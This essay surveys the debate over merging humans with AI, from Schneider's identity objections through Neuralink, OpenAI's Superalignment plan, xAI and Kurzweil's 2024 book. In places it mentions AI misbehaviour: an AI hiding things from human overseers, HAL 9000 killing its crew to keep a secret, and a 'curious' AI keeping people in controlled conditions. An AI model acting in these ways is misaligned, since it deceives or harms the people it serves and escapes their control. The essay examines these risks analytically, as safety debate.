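Governments could also forbid AI systems that have no human partner. That would protect human–AI pairs from competition, but Musk had argued for merging on the premise that nobody could restrain AI development. The remaining option is to speed up the human part by moving it from neurons to faster hardware, as Moravec and Kurzweil had proposed.

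### Whether the person survives

Schneider is a transhumanist, someone who hopes that technology will greatly extend human life and intelligence, and she still thinks that a thorough merger could kill the people who try it. Her book *Artificial You* (2019) opens in 2045 at a "Center for Mind Design", where, as the Library of Congress (2025) summarizes it, shoppers can buy upgrades such as "Human Calculator", for mathematical genius, and "Hive Mind", for experiencing the thoughts of loved ones. In Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, the center may soon sell a package called "Merge", which gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. The argument against buying it runs roughly as follows:

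1. An enhancement is good for you only if you still exist afterward.
2. You still exist only if you keep your essential properties, the ones you can't lose without ceasing to be.
3. Philosophers disagree about what those properties are, and on some leading theories Merge would destroy them.
4. Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter, because whoever came out of the process would have your memories and would sincerely believe they were you.
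5. Buying Merge therefore means gambling with your life, and perhaps never learning that you lost.

The theory Turner and Schneider call brain-based materialism holds that a person is their brain and body, and that thought can't transfer to another material. If so, replacing enough of the brain with chips would at some point end the person, even if the result behaved exactly as before. Schneider calls this "brain drain".

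Kurzweil and many other transhumanists favor the view that a person is a pattern, like a program that could run on neurons or silicon. *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from Schneider's book, tests this view with a scene from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumor, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The android wakes up with his memories, but Jake is still lying in the scanner with the tumor. Both have the pattern, but they are two people, so having the pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

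Someone who believes that a person is a pattern could add that the person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. This correctly identifies Jake as the man who got up and left the scanner. But it also rules out surviving by being scanned and copied, which was the main attraction of uploading.

Gradual change offers a way around the problem. Kurzweil pointed out that the body constantly replaces its own material, and that even long-lived neurons exchange all their molecules in less than a month. He compared himself to the shape of a stream flowing past rocks, which lasts for years while the water moves on. If people survive this turnover, perhaps they could also survive the operation Moravec described, in which a surgeon replaces the brain one thin layer at a time while the patient stays awake. The change from the old brain to the new one is continuous, and it leaves no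 second Jake in the scanner.

This reply works well against the duplication problem until the surgery ends. After that, the mind is software, and anyone with access to the file can copy it. Moravec expected his patients to copy themselves, which again raises the question of which copy is the patient.

The comparison with ordinary turnover works less well against brain-based materialism. Ordinary turnover replaces molecules with others of the same kind inside a living cell, whereas Merge replaces the cells with something else. Making each step small doesn't help much, since a man who loses his hair one strand at a time still goes bald. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider describes someone who adds a memory chip, then an internet chip years later, and then more and more. Neither side has a convincing answer to her question, "At what point will you even be you?"

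Turner and Schneider treat consciousness as a separate question that experiments might settle. If a chip replaced tissue in a part of the brain responsible for consciousness and the patient reported losing some aspect of experience, that kind of chip would be the wrong material. The test is better at detecting failure than confirming success, because a patient whose chip perfectly reproduced the old tissue's signals would presumably give the same reports whether or not they felt anything.

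The identity objection is weaker for an implant that leaves the brain intact. Turner and Schneider advise people to supplement brain tissue rather than replace it, though they caution that a radical enough addition might still end a person. An implant probably preserves the person but leaves them too slow to keep up with AI. The objection mostly concerns mergers that might be fast enough, such as uploading, because the upload might be somebody else.

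Someone might accept that. Schneider notes that people who think the self is an illusion could still want to merge as a form of succession, to create a more intelligent successor. She also told Horgan that she would normally stick to slow biological enhancements but might take a chance on brain chips if a tumor were about to kill her. People who expect AI to kill them soon could reason the same way and see merging as a hedge.

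### Brain surgery as a warning sign

Russell doubted that merging with machines was the best future available, even if it worked. He wrote that if people "need brain surgery merely to survive the threat posed by their own technology", perhaps they have made a mistake. He was fairly open-minded about the difficulty, although Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) summarized his answer to merging as "Sounds hard".

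Doug Hill had a similar reaction to Urban's essay in 2017. On his blog, The Question Concerning Technology, he asked whether Neuralink was Musk's defense against AI or his surrender to it, and concluded that it was both. He thought people should try to become less like cyborgs.

Musk could agree with nearly all of this. He had said in 2015 that nobody should build superintelligence, so he also thought humanity was making a mistake. But people still want protection from a danger that others were wrong to create. Russell's remark doesn't show that merger would fail to protect them, and it is a weak objection to anyone who has sincerely given up on preventing the danger.

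Russell's argument is stronger if there is still time to correct the mistake, and he thought there was. He made two proposals that don't require surgery, though they may not work. The first was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. He made the second at a 2018 workshop, when he was asked what he would do if he knew that superintelligence was less than a decade away. He said he would persuade developers to hold off on general-purpose agents and build a system that only answers questions, while researchers worked on making it safe.

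### Interfaces as an aid to alignment

Some people who rejected the merger argument still thought brain interfaces could help with alignment. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, a November 2021 post, separates merging from two more modest uses. Interfaces might enhance alignment researchers, for example by giving them better memories, or improve the alignment techniques themselves. Several AI safety researchers had told its author that brain data could help with the second.

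niplav, who claims no expertise in either neuroscience or alignment, collected several such uses. An AI could show a person possible outcomes and read from their brain how much they liked each one. A person with a fast connection might follow an AI's reasoning in real time and notice if it was hiding something. People could even do a system's long-term planning, which niplav considers the part most likely to go wrong, and leave the short-term work to the machine. In each case the interface is part of a method for aligning AI, and the method could fail for reasons that have nothing to do with bandwidth. Brain ratings, for instance, might reflect what a person craves more than what they value.

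niplav's other doubt was that better interfaces would also speed up the people building more powerful AI, so both sides of the race would gain. The exception would be a company that got far ahead and supplied its devices only to alignment researchers. After collecting all the arguments, niplav raised the estimated value of interface research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, and still expected work on understanding the insides of AI systems to do more good per dollar.

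Interest continued after 2021, and a workshop in January 2023 ranked ways neurotechnology might help with alignment by impact, feasibility, timing and cost. A commenter on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* admitted that good interfaces might come too late but thought them worth developing anyway, because they draw mostly on different money and expertise from other alignment work. This is a decent answer to niplav's worry about opportunity cost, though it is weaker for someone like Musk, who could have funded other alignment work instead.

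### A solution or a hedge

The control objection is enough to reject merger as a solution. Musk and Kurzweil expected the connection to bring the AI's goals into line with the person's, but nobody in this debate explained how it would. If someone must first align the AI by other means, merger hasn't solved the problem. The competition objection weakens the case further, because even a person with a loyal AI could lose out to systems with no slow human part. Uploading the person's mind is the obvious way to avoid that disadvantage, but the person may not survive it.

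A hedge doesn't have to meet the same standard, because it only has to improve the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent, and that there is a 10 percent chance of good interfaces arriving in time, which would cut the risk to 15 percent. The overall risk then falls to 19.5 percent. With eight billion lives at stake, that reduction would save an average of 40 million lives.

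If the interfaces instead gave misaligned AI a route into people's heads and raised the risk to 30 percent, the overall risk would rise to 21 percent. The feasibility objection therefore reduces the benefit of the hedge, but the control objection could mean that the hedge adds risk. This makes the hedge easiest to defend for devices that read from the brain without writing to it and for uses that help people supervise AI, though neither would provide the third layer that Musk had promised.

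## 2019 to 2024: merger talk recedes as leaders build frontier AI

Between 2019 and 2024, merging with AI dropped out of the main public plans of Altman and OpenAI. Musk kept recommending it, but he also started an AI company whose approach to safety did not involve brains. Kernel had turned to helmets and Facebook to wristbands, leaving Musk as the only well-known advocate of merging still building an implant.

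### What Altman and OpenAI published

Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Four texts from the next five years show what he and the company told the public about the future of AI. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman wrote about AI's effects on the economy. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023) explained how the company hoped to manage the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new research team at OpenAI. Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* followed in September 2024.

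| Text | Recommends merging? | Closest passage | Route to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) | No | AI may become a companion | Hardly discussed; the proposals are about sharing wealth |
| *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) | No | Society and AI can "co-evolve" | Gradual release, better alignment methods, audits, government oversight |
| *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) | No | None | AI systems that do alignment research |
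| *The Intelligence Age* (2024) | No | AI gives people tools to solve hard problems | Caution about the risks, with few details |

OpenAI used "co-evolve" to mean that releasing AI gradually would give people and institutions time to adapt. This was a much more modest idea than merger, although the word can suggest merger and Johnson had used it in 2016 when he complained about keyboards. OpenAI also hoped AGI would be "an amplifier of humanity", but a tool can amplify what people do without merging with them.

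Altman's 2017 essay defined the merge loosely enough to include an AI companion, so he was still predicting the mild version, but he no longer claimed that merging would keep people safe. In 2017 he had expected humans and AI to fight over which species would dominate, whereas his 2021 essay is about how people divide wealth. He expected AI to shift wealth from workers to the owners of companies and land, and he proposed taxing companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult citizen.

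By 2024 Altman thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). If "a few" means three, that is December 2032. He had wanted a merge because of the prospect of superhuman AI, but now that it was apparently eight years away, he mainly asked for more chips and energy to make AI cheap enough for everyone.

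Altman's later silence on merging was not a dramatic change, since he had argued for it only once in writing, in a short essay, and had mentioned it in an interview or two. Three of the four later texts also deal with company strategy or public policy, where a remark about uploading one's brain would have been out of place. The texts show that merger was not part of OpenAI's stated plan, but not that Altman had stopped believing in it, and his return to the subject in 2025 suggests that he hadn't.

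### AI to supervise AI

OpenAI's diagnosis in 2023 was close to Musk's. Developers usually aligned chatbots by having people rate their answers and training the chatbots to produce answers that people rated highly. OpenAI pointed out that this method depends on people being able to judge the answers, which they won't be able to do reliably for a system much smarter than they are. Musk also thought people would be too limited to keep up, but he wanted to upgrade them, while OpenAI wanted to give them better help.

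The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher that was roughly as capable as a human one, then run it on huge amounts of computing power so that it could work out how to align its successors. Getting the first one right would take three kinds of work:

- AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone.
- Automated tools would search the model for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
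- The team would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst of them.

OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far and set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years.

OpenAI's plan faces the same regress as Kurzweil's idea of using a more intelligent AI to stop a hostile one, because someone has to align the automated researcher. OpenAI proposed to start with a system that people could still check, and to have each generation help check the next. This could fail at any step, but researchers could start testing parts of it on existing models. They could not test whether a high-bandwidth implant makes an AI share its user's goals, because no such implant existed.

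OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. Altman did not return to the idea of merging humans with AI in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay he published four months later.

### Musk keeps the goal

Neuralink gave its first public demonstration on July 16, 2019, in San Francisco. It had made flexible electrode threads thinner than a hair and a robot that sewed them into the brain. Rats had already received the device, and Musk let slip that a monkey had used one to control a computer. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*, he said the purpose was to treat serious illnesses and, in the long run, "to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI".

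Musk's reasoning hadn't changed much since his house cat comparison. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is almost ready to start reading human minds* (2019) reports his view that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a brain interface would give them the "option to go along for the ride". But he said that reaching symbiosis with AI "will take a long time", partly because it is hard to get federal approval for a brain implant (Euronews, 2019). He still hoped to have a device in a human patient by the end of 2020.

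When Fridman interviewed Musk later in 2019, he offered three ways to escape harm from AI: safety research and policy, settling other planets, and merging with AI. Musk started with the first, saying that AI safety needed more investment and that AI needed a government regulator, though he expected one only after a disaster. Later he repeated his line about joining what you can't beat, and put the chance that Neuralink would let people merge with AI at "above zero percent". He suggested the chance had been about one in a million and might improve to one in a thousand, then one in a hundred, then one in ten.

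He was half joking, with a reference to the film *Dumb and Dumber*, so the numbers carry little weight. But one-in-a-million odds would alarm anyone who considered merger a solution to the control problem, as Musk had suggested in 2016, and merger makes much more sense at those odds as a hedge.

The pattern was similar in August 2020, when Neuralink presented a pig named Gertrude with an implant that transmitted her brain activity wirelessly. The first trials would be for people with severe spinal cord injuries. Musk nonetheless said that a good "AI symbiosis" would be important "from an existential threat perspective", and that it would let "the combined will of the people of Earth" control the future (CleanTechnica, *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People”*, 2020).

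### xAI and the curious machine

In July 2023 Musk launched xAI, which builds its own AI models, including the chatbot Grok. He said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way". NBC San Diego described his move into the AI industry as a kind of "if you can't beat 'em, join 'em". Musk had used the same saying to Rogan in 2018 about merging with AI.

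Musk thought the safest AI for xAI to build would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He expected such an AI to try to understand the universe and to be "pro-humanity", because a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would require someone to choose whose morality to use.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, the blogger Scott Alexander expresses affection for the idea of a curious AI and agrees that writing one culture's values into an AI feels creepy. But he argues that the plan wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. Developers would have to make an AI truly curious, not just good at seeming so, which is the alignment problem again with curiosity as the value to instill. Even if they succeeded, the AI could be fascinated by people and still prefer to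 keep a few thousand of them in controlled conditions, much as biologists find mice extremely interesting without generally benefiting them.

The xAI plan also gives people a very different role from the Neuralink plan. People would supply the AI's goals by being part of it under the Neuralink plan, while xAI's AI would have its own goal and keep people around because they contribute to that goal. This second role seems a lot like that of the house cat, which Musk had warned people could become.

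Starting xAI also fits awkwardly with Musk's earlier wish that superintelligence not arrive too far ahead of the interface. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that to win, a company must have the most computing power for training and add to it faster than everyone else. He would probably argue that he had little effect on when superintelligence arrives, since he said that if xAI got there first, its rivals would be at most about a year behind. If that's right, xAI could influence what kind of AI came first without much changing when it came, though every company in a race can make the same argument.

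### Neuralink's road to a patient

Neuralink had always planned to start with medicine, and its focus on paralysis in these years followed that plan. The medical work took so long that the rest of the plan had to wait.

Neuralink's animal experiments went on for years and drew a lot of criticism. In April 2021 the company released a video of a monkey named Pager playing the video game Pong with his mind. The video had 5.7 million views when Fortune investigated the company. Another laboratory had shown a monkey moving a cursor with brain signals in 2002, but Neuralink's implant was wireless and had many more electrodes. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, an advocacy group, alleged that 15 of at least 23 monkeys had died or been put down because of experiments Neuralink conducted with the University of California, Davis. Neuralink denied mistreating them. The Department of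 Agriculture told lawmakers in 2023 that its inspection had found no violations beyond a 2019 incident that the company had reported itself.

Most of Neuralink's founders left. The neurosurgeon Benjamin Rapoport left in 2018, later citing safety concerns, and started Precision Neuroscience, whose electrodes rest on the surface of the brain instead of piercing it. Stat News reported in August 2020 that three of the eight founding scientists remained, after years of conflict between rushed deadlines and the slow pace of science. Max Hodak, the president, had left by May 2021. This history suggests that Musk's urgency, which came partly from his fears about AI, was hard to combine with developing a safe implant, though it doesn't show that anyone had lost faith in merging with AI.

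Reuters' *U.S. regulators rejected Elon Musk's bid to test brain chips in humans* reported that Musk had predicted at least four times from 2019 onward that human trials would start soon. But Neuralink didn't ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission until early 2022, and the FDA refused, listing dozens of problems. Its main concerns, according to The National (2023), were the lithium battery, the risk that the tiny wires would migrate through the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. A refusal isn't unusual, since the FDA approves only about two in three such applications on the first round, according to Gizmodo. It approved Neuralink's trial in May 2023.

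On January 28, 2024, a surgical team implanted Neuralink's device in Noland Arbaugh, a 29-year-old man paralyzed below the neck by a diving accident. This was about three years later than Musk had forecast in 2019. Arbaugh learned to move a cursor by thinking about it, and in March he appeared on a livestream playing chess and controlling his music. He has said the implant gave him back much of his independence.

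Then the threads started to come out of Arbaugh's brain, which had moved about three times as much as Neuralink expected. He reported that 85 percent of them had detached. The company recovered much of the lost performance by changing the software that interprets the signals. In an update broadcast that July, Neuralink (2024) explained what it would do differently for its next patient. The surgeons reduced the second patient's brain movement and left a smaller gap between the implant and the surface of the brain. In early August, about 400 of his 1,024 electrodes were providing signals, and he reportedly had no trouble with the threads.

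In August 2024 Musk told Fridman that Arbaugh had doubled the world record for controlling a computer by brain signals, even with only 10 to 15 percent of the electrodes working. The transcript gives Arbaugh's speed as "a bit per second", almost certainly a mishearing of "eight bits". The test involves clicking on equally likely targets, so the fairest comparison is with the upper-limit estimate for thumb typing, which was 14 bits per second. Eight bits per second is wonderful for someone who can't use his hands, but it would be slower than thumb typing for someone who can.

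Arbaugh's device also has very little to do with merging with AI. It detects the movements he intends and sends them to a computer, and he sees the result on a screen like anyone else. It doesn't require an AI to share his goals, and it gives him no more control over one than a mouse would.

### Talking to a tree

In the 2024 interview, Musk made his fullest statement on merger since 2018. He said that Neuralink's long-term aim was still to "improve the AI human symbiosis" through higher bandwidth. He said AI could communicate at terabits per second while people manage a few bits, so communicating with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for the AI. He expected hundreds of millions of people to have a Neuralink within a couple of decades and thought people might be "some sort of futuristic cyborg" in 10 or 15 years.

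Fridman asked Musk whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety. Musk replied that it "may help with AI safety", but that he wouldn't call it a panacea or a sure thing. He said that because people communicate slowly, the link between what they collectively want and what AI does could weaken. He compared this to someone wanting to make a plant happy when the plant "is not saying a lot".

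This is quite different from the third layer he described to Urban in 2017. In the plant version there are clearly two parties, and one already wants to make the other happy and lacks only information. This argument is more modest and easier to defend, because an AI that cares about people could presumably serve them better if it knew more about what they wanted. But giving an AI more information wouldn't protect people if it didn't care about them.

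Musk also conceded that a faster connection would probably make people's communication "far more verbose", whereas squeezing an idea into a few words forces them to work out what matters most. He compared this to modern phone apps, which take up megabytes to do what once fit in kilobytes. If he's right, sending a thousand times as much data would convey much less than a thousand times as much meaning, which weakens the case for bandwidth.

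His estimate of how slowly people communicate has a similar problem. He put the average person's output at less than one bit per second over a whole day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many words. That average includes the many hours when people are asleep or have nothing to tell a computer, which an implant wouldn't change.

He guessed that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in five years. That would require its speed to double about every three and a half months, starting from eight bits per second.

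According to Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, Neuralink would treat damaged neurons first and consider enhancing healthy people only after thousands of patients had used the device for years at minimal risk. Musk did want to give paralyzed patients faster communication than an ordinary person has, saying, "While we're in there, why not?"

Later in the interview, Fridman asked how to build superintelligence without hurting humanity, and Musk talked about truthfulness. He worried that developers who trained an AI to lie, even for good reasons, might end up with something like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew to keep a secret. He didn't mention Neuralink. He still hoped for merger in the long term, but it was no longer his first answer to a question about safety.

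### Why the talk receded

Merger talk may have receded because AI advanced faster than brain implants. In 2017 Musk expected a medical product in about four years, but seven years later Neuralink had two trial patients. Over the same period OpenAI went from a small laboratory to releasing ChatGPT. In 2024 the leaders forecast that superintelligence might arrive around 2032 and cyborgs between 2034 and 2039, too late for merger to serve as a hedge against it.

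The idea that slow progress on implants changed anyone's mind is an inference, and some evidence goes against it. Musk knew well how slowly the implants were progressing, yet he was the one who kept talking about merging. Altman's version had never depended on implants, since he counted friendship with a chatbot as a merge. If anything, ChatGPT's success should have made that kind of merge look closer.

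Regulation explains much of Neuralink's decision to treat patients first. Kenneth Shepard, who researches brain interfaces at Columbia University, told Axios in 2019 that the FDA approves an implant only if the benefits far outweigh the risks, which makes approval for healthy people unlikely. Musk himself gave the same reason. But regulation doesn't explain why OpenAI, which had no implant to get approved, didn't mention merging.

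For OpenAI, the most plausible explanation is that it had a different plan. It called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem", and a company full of machine learning researchers would naturally prefer that to a problem requiring neurosurgery. The plan is documented, but no public statement shows that it replaced merger in Altman's thinking. OpenAI's researchers were already working on alignment when he wrote *The Merge*, so he had once been open to both. By 2023, alignment research had gained models to work on and a large budget, while the merge had not advanced beyond his essay.

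The last explanation is commercial, though it is speculative. A company that sells AI to schools and businesses has an obvious reason to call it a tool rather than a species that will enslave people unless they merge with it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, about its first Super Bowl advertisement, refers to getting "the tool" into as many hands as possible. Musk told listeners at xAI's launch that he wanted to make "a useful tool for people, or businesses, or whatever", as Fast Company Middle East reported. But selling AI didn't always stop leaders from talking about merger. Musk talked about cyborgs while he was selling Grok, and Altman took up the merge again in 2025, when OpenAI had more customers than ever.

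## 2024: Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Nearer

While other leaders talked less about merging with AI, Kurzweil wrote a new book about it. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, came out in June 2024, when he was 76 and working at Google as a principal researcher and "AI visionary". It makes three main predictions:

- By 2029, an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil thinks such an AI will be so far beyond the best humans in most fields that it will have to play dumb to pass.
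- During the 2030s, people will connect the upper levels of the neocortex to computers in the cloud.
- By 2045, these connections will have multiplied human intelligence millions of times. This is what he means by the Singularity.

### Virtual neurons

Kurzweil's plan for the link depends on a theory of how the neocortex works. According to a Cato Institute review, he thinks the neocortex repeats one simple module of about 100 neurons. Each module learns to recognize a pattern, and the modules organize themselves into a hierarchy in which higher levels deal with more sophisticated concepts. A low level might respond to the edge of a printed letter, and a much higher one to irony.

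Kurzweil estimates that brains grew by roughly a cubic inch every 100,000 years, and the skull limits how many levels can fit. He wants to add more levels in software, as "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". These would presumably take input from the top biological levels and send results back down. They would allow more abstract thoughts than any unaided person can have, and would run on hardware that completes several billion cycles per second, compared with several hundred for neurons.

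Kurzweil's link would add processing as well as data, which partly answers Bostrom's objection that the brain couldn't use faster incoming data. But it doesn't answer Bostrom's other point, that software able to do the work of a cortex is already an AI and doesn't need a brain.

The hardware would be the nanobots of the 2005 book. In The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, the science writer Sam Kean describes the procedure Kurzweil has in mind, in which billions of them enter the bloodstream, work their way into the brain and implant electrodes there. Kurzweil calls this "noninvasive", and Kean concludes that the two of them define the word very differently. Engineers would need to invent at least three things:

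- robots that can travel through capillaries, find the right neurons and stay beside them for years without harming the brain
- a way to power billions of these robots and to carry their signals through the skull
- software that can interpret the top levels of one particular person's cortex and send back something that person can understand.

The software may be the hardest part, and Kean finds a reason for doubt in Kurzweil's own book. When IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it correctly identified the European Parliament from a clue about an elected body with 736 members, but its third guess was "universal suffrage". Kurzweil comments that such systems reach their answers by processes very unlike human thought, and Kean wonders whether connecting one to a brain would produce only a jumble. The virtual layers could perhaps learn to work with a brain gradually,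 much as brains have learned to use cochlear implants, but they would need a working link to learn from.

Some researchers are pursuing similar ideas. The MIT Media Lab's 2026 announcement *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale* describes tiny electronic devices that might act as "synthetic electronic neurons" and add computing power to the brain, though the lab expects this only "in the longer term".

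### The dates since 2005

Kurzweil kept his two famous dates and changed much of what was supposed to happen between them.

| Forecast | Around 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| Nanotechnology matures | 2020s | 2030s |
| Thinking becomes mostly nonbiological | Start of the 2030s | Late 2030s |
| Computing power per dollar doubles | About every year | About every 16 months |
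| Growth in intelligence by the 2040s | A billionfold | Millions-fold |

The change in doubling time made a large difference over 18 years. Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. Doubling every year would have made it about 260,000 times as much. In 2005 Kurzweil also expected $1,000 to buy 10 quadrillion calculations per second by 2020, his estimate of what it would take to match a whole brain. In a June 2024 interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave the latest figure as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. After inflation, that is roughly a fiftieth of what he had forecast for 2020.

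Kurzweil now predicts a smaller gain in intelligence at the Singularity than he once did. In an earlier interview, TIME's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, he expected people to multiply their intelligence "a billionfold" by the 2040s. Getting from a millionfold to a billionfold takes ten doublings, or about 13 years at the new rate, so by the old standard the Singularity would now arrive around 2058. This comparison is rough, because he hasn't always measured the same thing and "millions-fold" is vague.

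Reviewers disagreed about how much credit Kurzweil deserves. He scored his own forecasts at 86 percent accurate in 2010, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* says many of his long-range claims about computing have "landed on dimes". A reviewer in Nautilus objected that he treats progress as a straight line, when the history of technology is full of dead ends.

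Both have a point, since Kurzweil's forecasts have been more accurate on computing than on biology and nanotechnology. Kean explains that "there's no Moore's Law for tomatoes". Crops take time to grow, and drugs must be tested on living creatures, however fast computers get. Merging humans with AI is partly a medical project, so his forecast of it belongs with those that have tended to run late.

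### Language models arrive without a link

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made Kurzweil's forecast for AI respectable. He told Science Friday that when experts met at Stanford to discuss his 1999 prediction, their average estimate was that human-level AI would take a hundred years. As late as 2018, AI experts in a survey expected it around 2060. Forecasts on the website Metaculus had settled on 2029 by May 2022 and have since dipped as low as 2026, which Kurzweil jokes puts him in the "slow-timelines camp". Kirkus Reviews called his forecast "plausible, if not inevitable". In *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, Honigmann (2024) thought Kurzweil now looked conservative beside much of Silicon Valley.

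But language models also separated the two halves of his forecast, human-level AI and the merging of brains with computers. In 2005 Kurzweil expected researchers to reach human-level AI by working out how the brain works, and he considered it "conservative" to predict good models of the entire brain by the mid-2020s. The same knowledge would have helped engineers connect brains to computers. In 2024 he instead credited recent progress to cheap computing power and many-layered neural networks, which resemble brains only roughly. AI had advanced without the brain models, but connecting brains to computers still requires them. As The American Scholar points out, Kurzweil admits that scientists have only a vague idea of how human cognition works.

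Kurzweil's central claim about AI and people is that once the cortex connects to the cloud, AI will stop being a competitor and "become an extension of ourselves". But the public got powerful AI without a brain link. He would say that the extension has already begun in a mild form, since people carry phones and can use language models to program computers in ordinary English. He told Science Friday that phones do the same job as the future link, only "a little slow".

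Someone who uses a chatbot to write better reports has extended their abilities in this mild sense. But their employer can use the same chatbot to write the reports without them. The chatbot is then a competitor, since a part of someone's own mind couldn't take their job. Nothing in Kurzweil's account guarantees that AI will extend people's abilities rather than compete with them before the brain–computer link exists. Even then, linking some people to AI wouldn't stop companies from running AI systems with no human attached.

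Kurzweil's timetable also has a gap, because he expects AI to surpass people by 2029 but the link to arrive at some point in the 2030s. He expects people to engineer the link "aided by superhuman AI", so they would have to trust a superhuman AI to help design devices for their brains before they had merged with it. If they can safely do that, something other than merger has already made the AI trustworthy.

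### What Kurzweil would do about the danger

Kurzweil relies mostly on the same technical and political safeguards as people who have no interest in merging with AI. He writes that if humanity fails to meet the challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question", and the book has a 20-page chapter called "Peril". According to the Cato Institute's summary, he sees three risks from superintelligent AI. People may misuse an AI that works as intended, its programmers may give it instructions that don't match what they want ("outer misalignment"), or it may learn harmful ways of pursuing the goal they gave it ("inner misalignment").

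*The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), adapted from the book and published the same month, sets out his remedies. He supports research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which is meant to make an AI report everything relevant it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. He praises the principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, which he attended, including one that people should be able to find out why an AI caused harm. He welcomes the European Union's AI Act, though he expects early regulation to contain mistakes. He says the most important approach to keeping AI safe is to "protect and improve on our human governance and social institutions".

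In this passage, merging complicates safety. Governments say that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and Kurzweil asks what "human" will mean when people make decisions with brains that are largely nonbiological. He concludes that it is better to work on aligning AI than to rely on "the unstable distinction between humans and AI". This is reasonable, but it means the merger would weaken a familiar safeguard, the requirement that a human make the final decision.

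*The Singularity Is Nearer* repeats Kurzweil's earlier claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us, but gives a different reason. In 2005 the reason was that AI would be inside human bodies and brains. Now it is that AI grows out of the human economy, since people build it to solve real problems and each step has to find buyers. Kurzweil writes, "We are already a human-machine civilization."

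On this version, AI is already "us" without implants, so the argument gives no reason to get one. It is also weak, because buyers reward products they like, whether or not those products are good for them. Another weakness is that, as Kurzweil says in the same passage, military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and might neglect alignment. He presents the argument only as "one hopeful argument".

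The most damaging reviews criticized Kurzweil's treatment of politics, which matters because his main safeguard is good government. Honigmann called him "a master of all sciences except politics". His example was the book's statement that 3D-printed guns undetectable by scanners will require "a thoughtful re-evaluation of current regulations and policies". Rich (2024), in *Robots in your veins*, quoted Kurzweil's assurance that "society will adapt" and commented that optimism taken this far "becomes fatalism".

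The New Republic's reviewer found Kurzweil too trusting of governments and companies. The reviewer noted that he was disappointed when Meta stopped work on technology for translating brain activity into words, but showed no sign of worrying about what Meta might do with it. The Cato Institute's reviewer largely shares Kurzweil's dislike of precautionary regulation, but worried that he overlooks governments that would use AI to watch and censor their own citizens.

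When Science Friday asked whether AI would take over, Kurzweil answered "yes and no" and pointed to guidelines and to companies' fear of liability. He also said that developers put more effort into avoiding problems than into creating new technology. He gave no evidence for this, and it would be surprising given that developers are competing with each other.

### The same person, extended

Kurzweil thinks that a person who gradually extends their mind into the cloud remains the same person. His argument still rests on the view that a person is a pattern of information, for which he called himself a "patternist" in 2005. *The Singularity Is Nearer* compares a mind to a JPEG image, which looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a USB drive. If identity depends on the pattern, connecting to the cloud adds to it without interrupting it, much as people already let their phones remember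 driving directions.

This works better for extension than for replacement, because the original brain is still running, which avoids the worst of Schneider's objection about copies. But the JPEG comparison brings that objection back, since a picture can have a thousand identical copies and nobody can say which is the real one. The comparison fits the brain backups Kurzweil also wants people to make, but it does little to show that any particular backup is the person who made it.

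The philosopher Anna Sarosiek (2025) rejects the comparison altogether. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, she argues that experience depends on having a vulnerable body, because things matter to a creature that can lose them. An uploaded mind might copy someone's thinking without feeling anything. This objection applies mainly to uploads, since an extended person would still have a body. Her doubts about shared minds also apply to extended people, because it may become unclear where one person ends and the next begins if many of them think through the same network.

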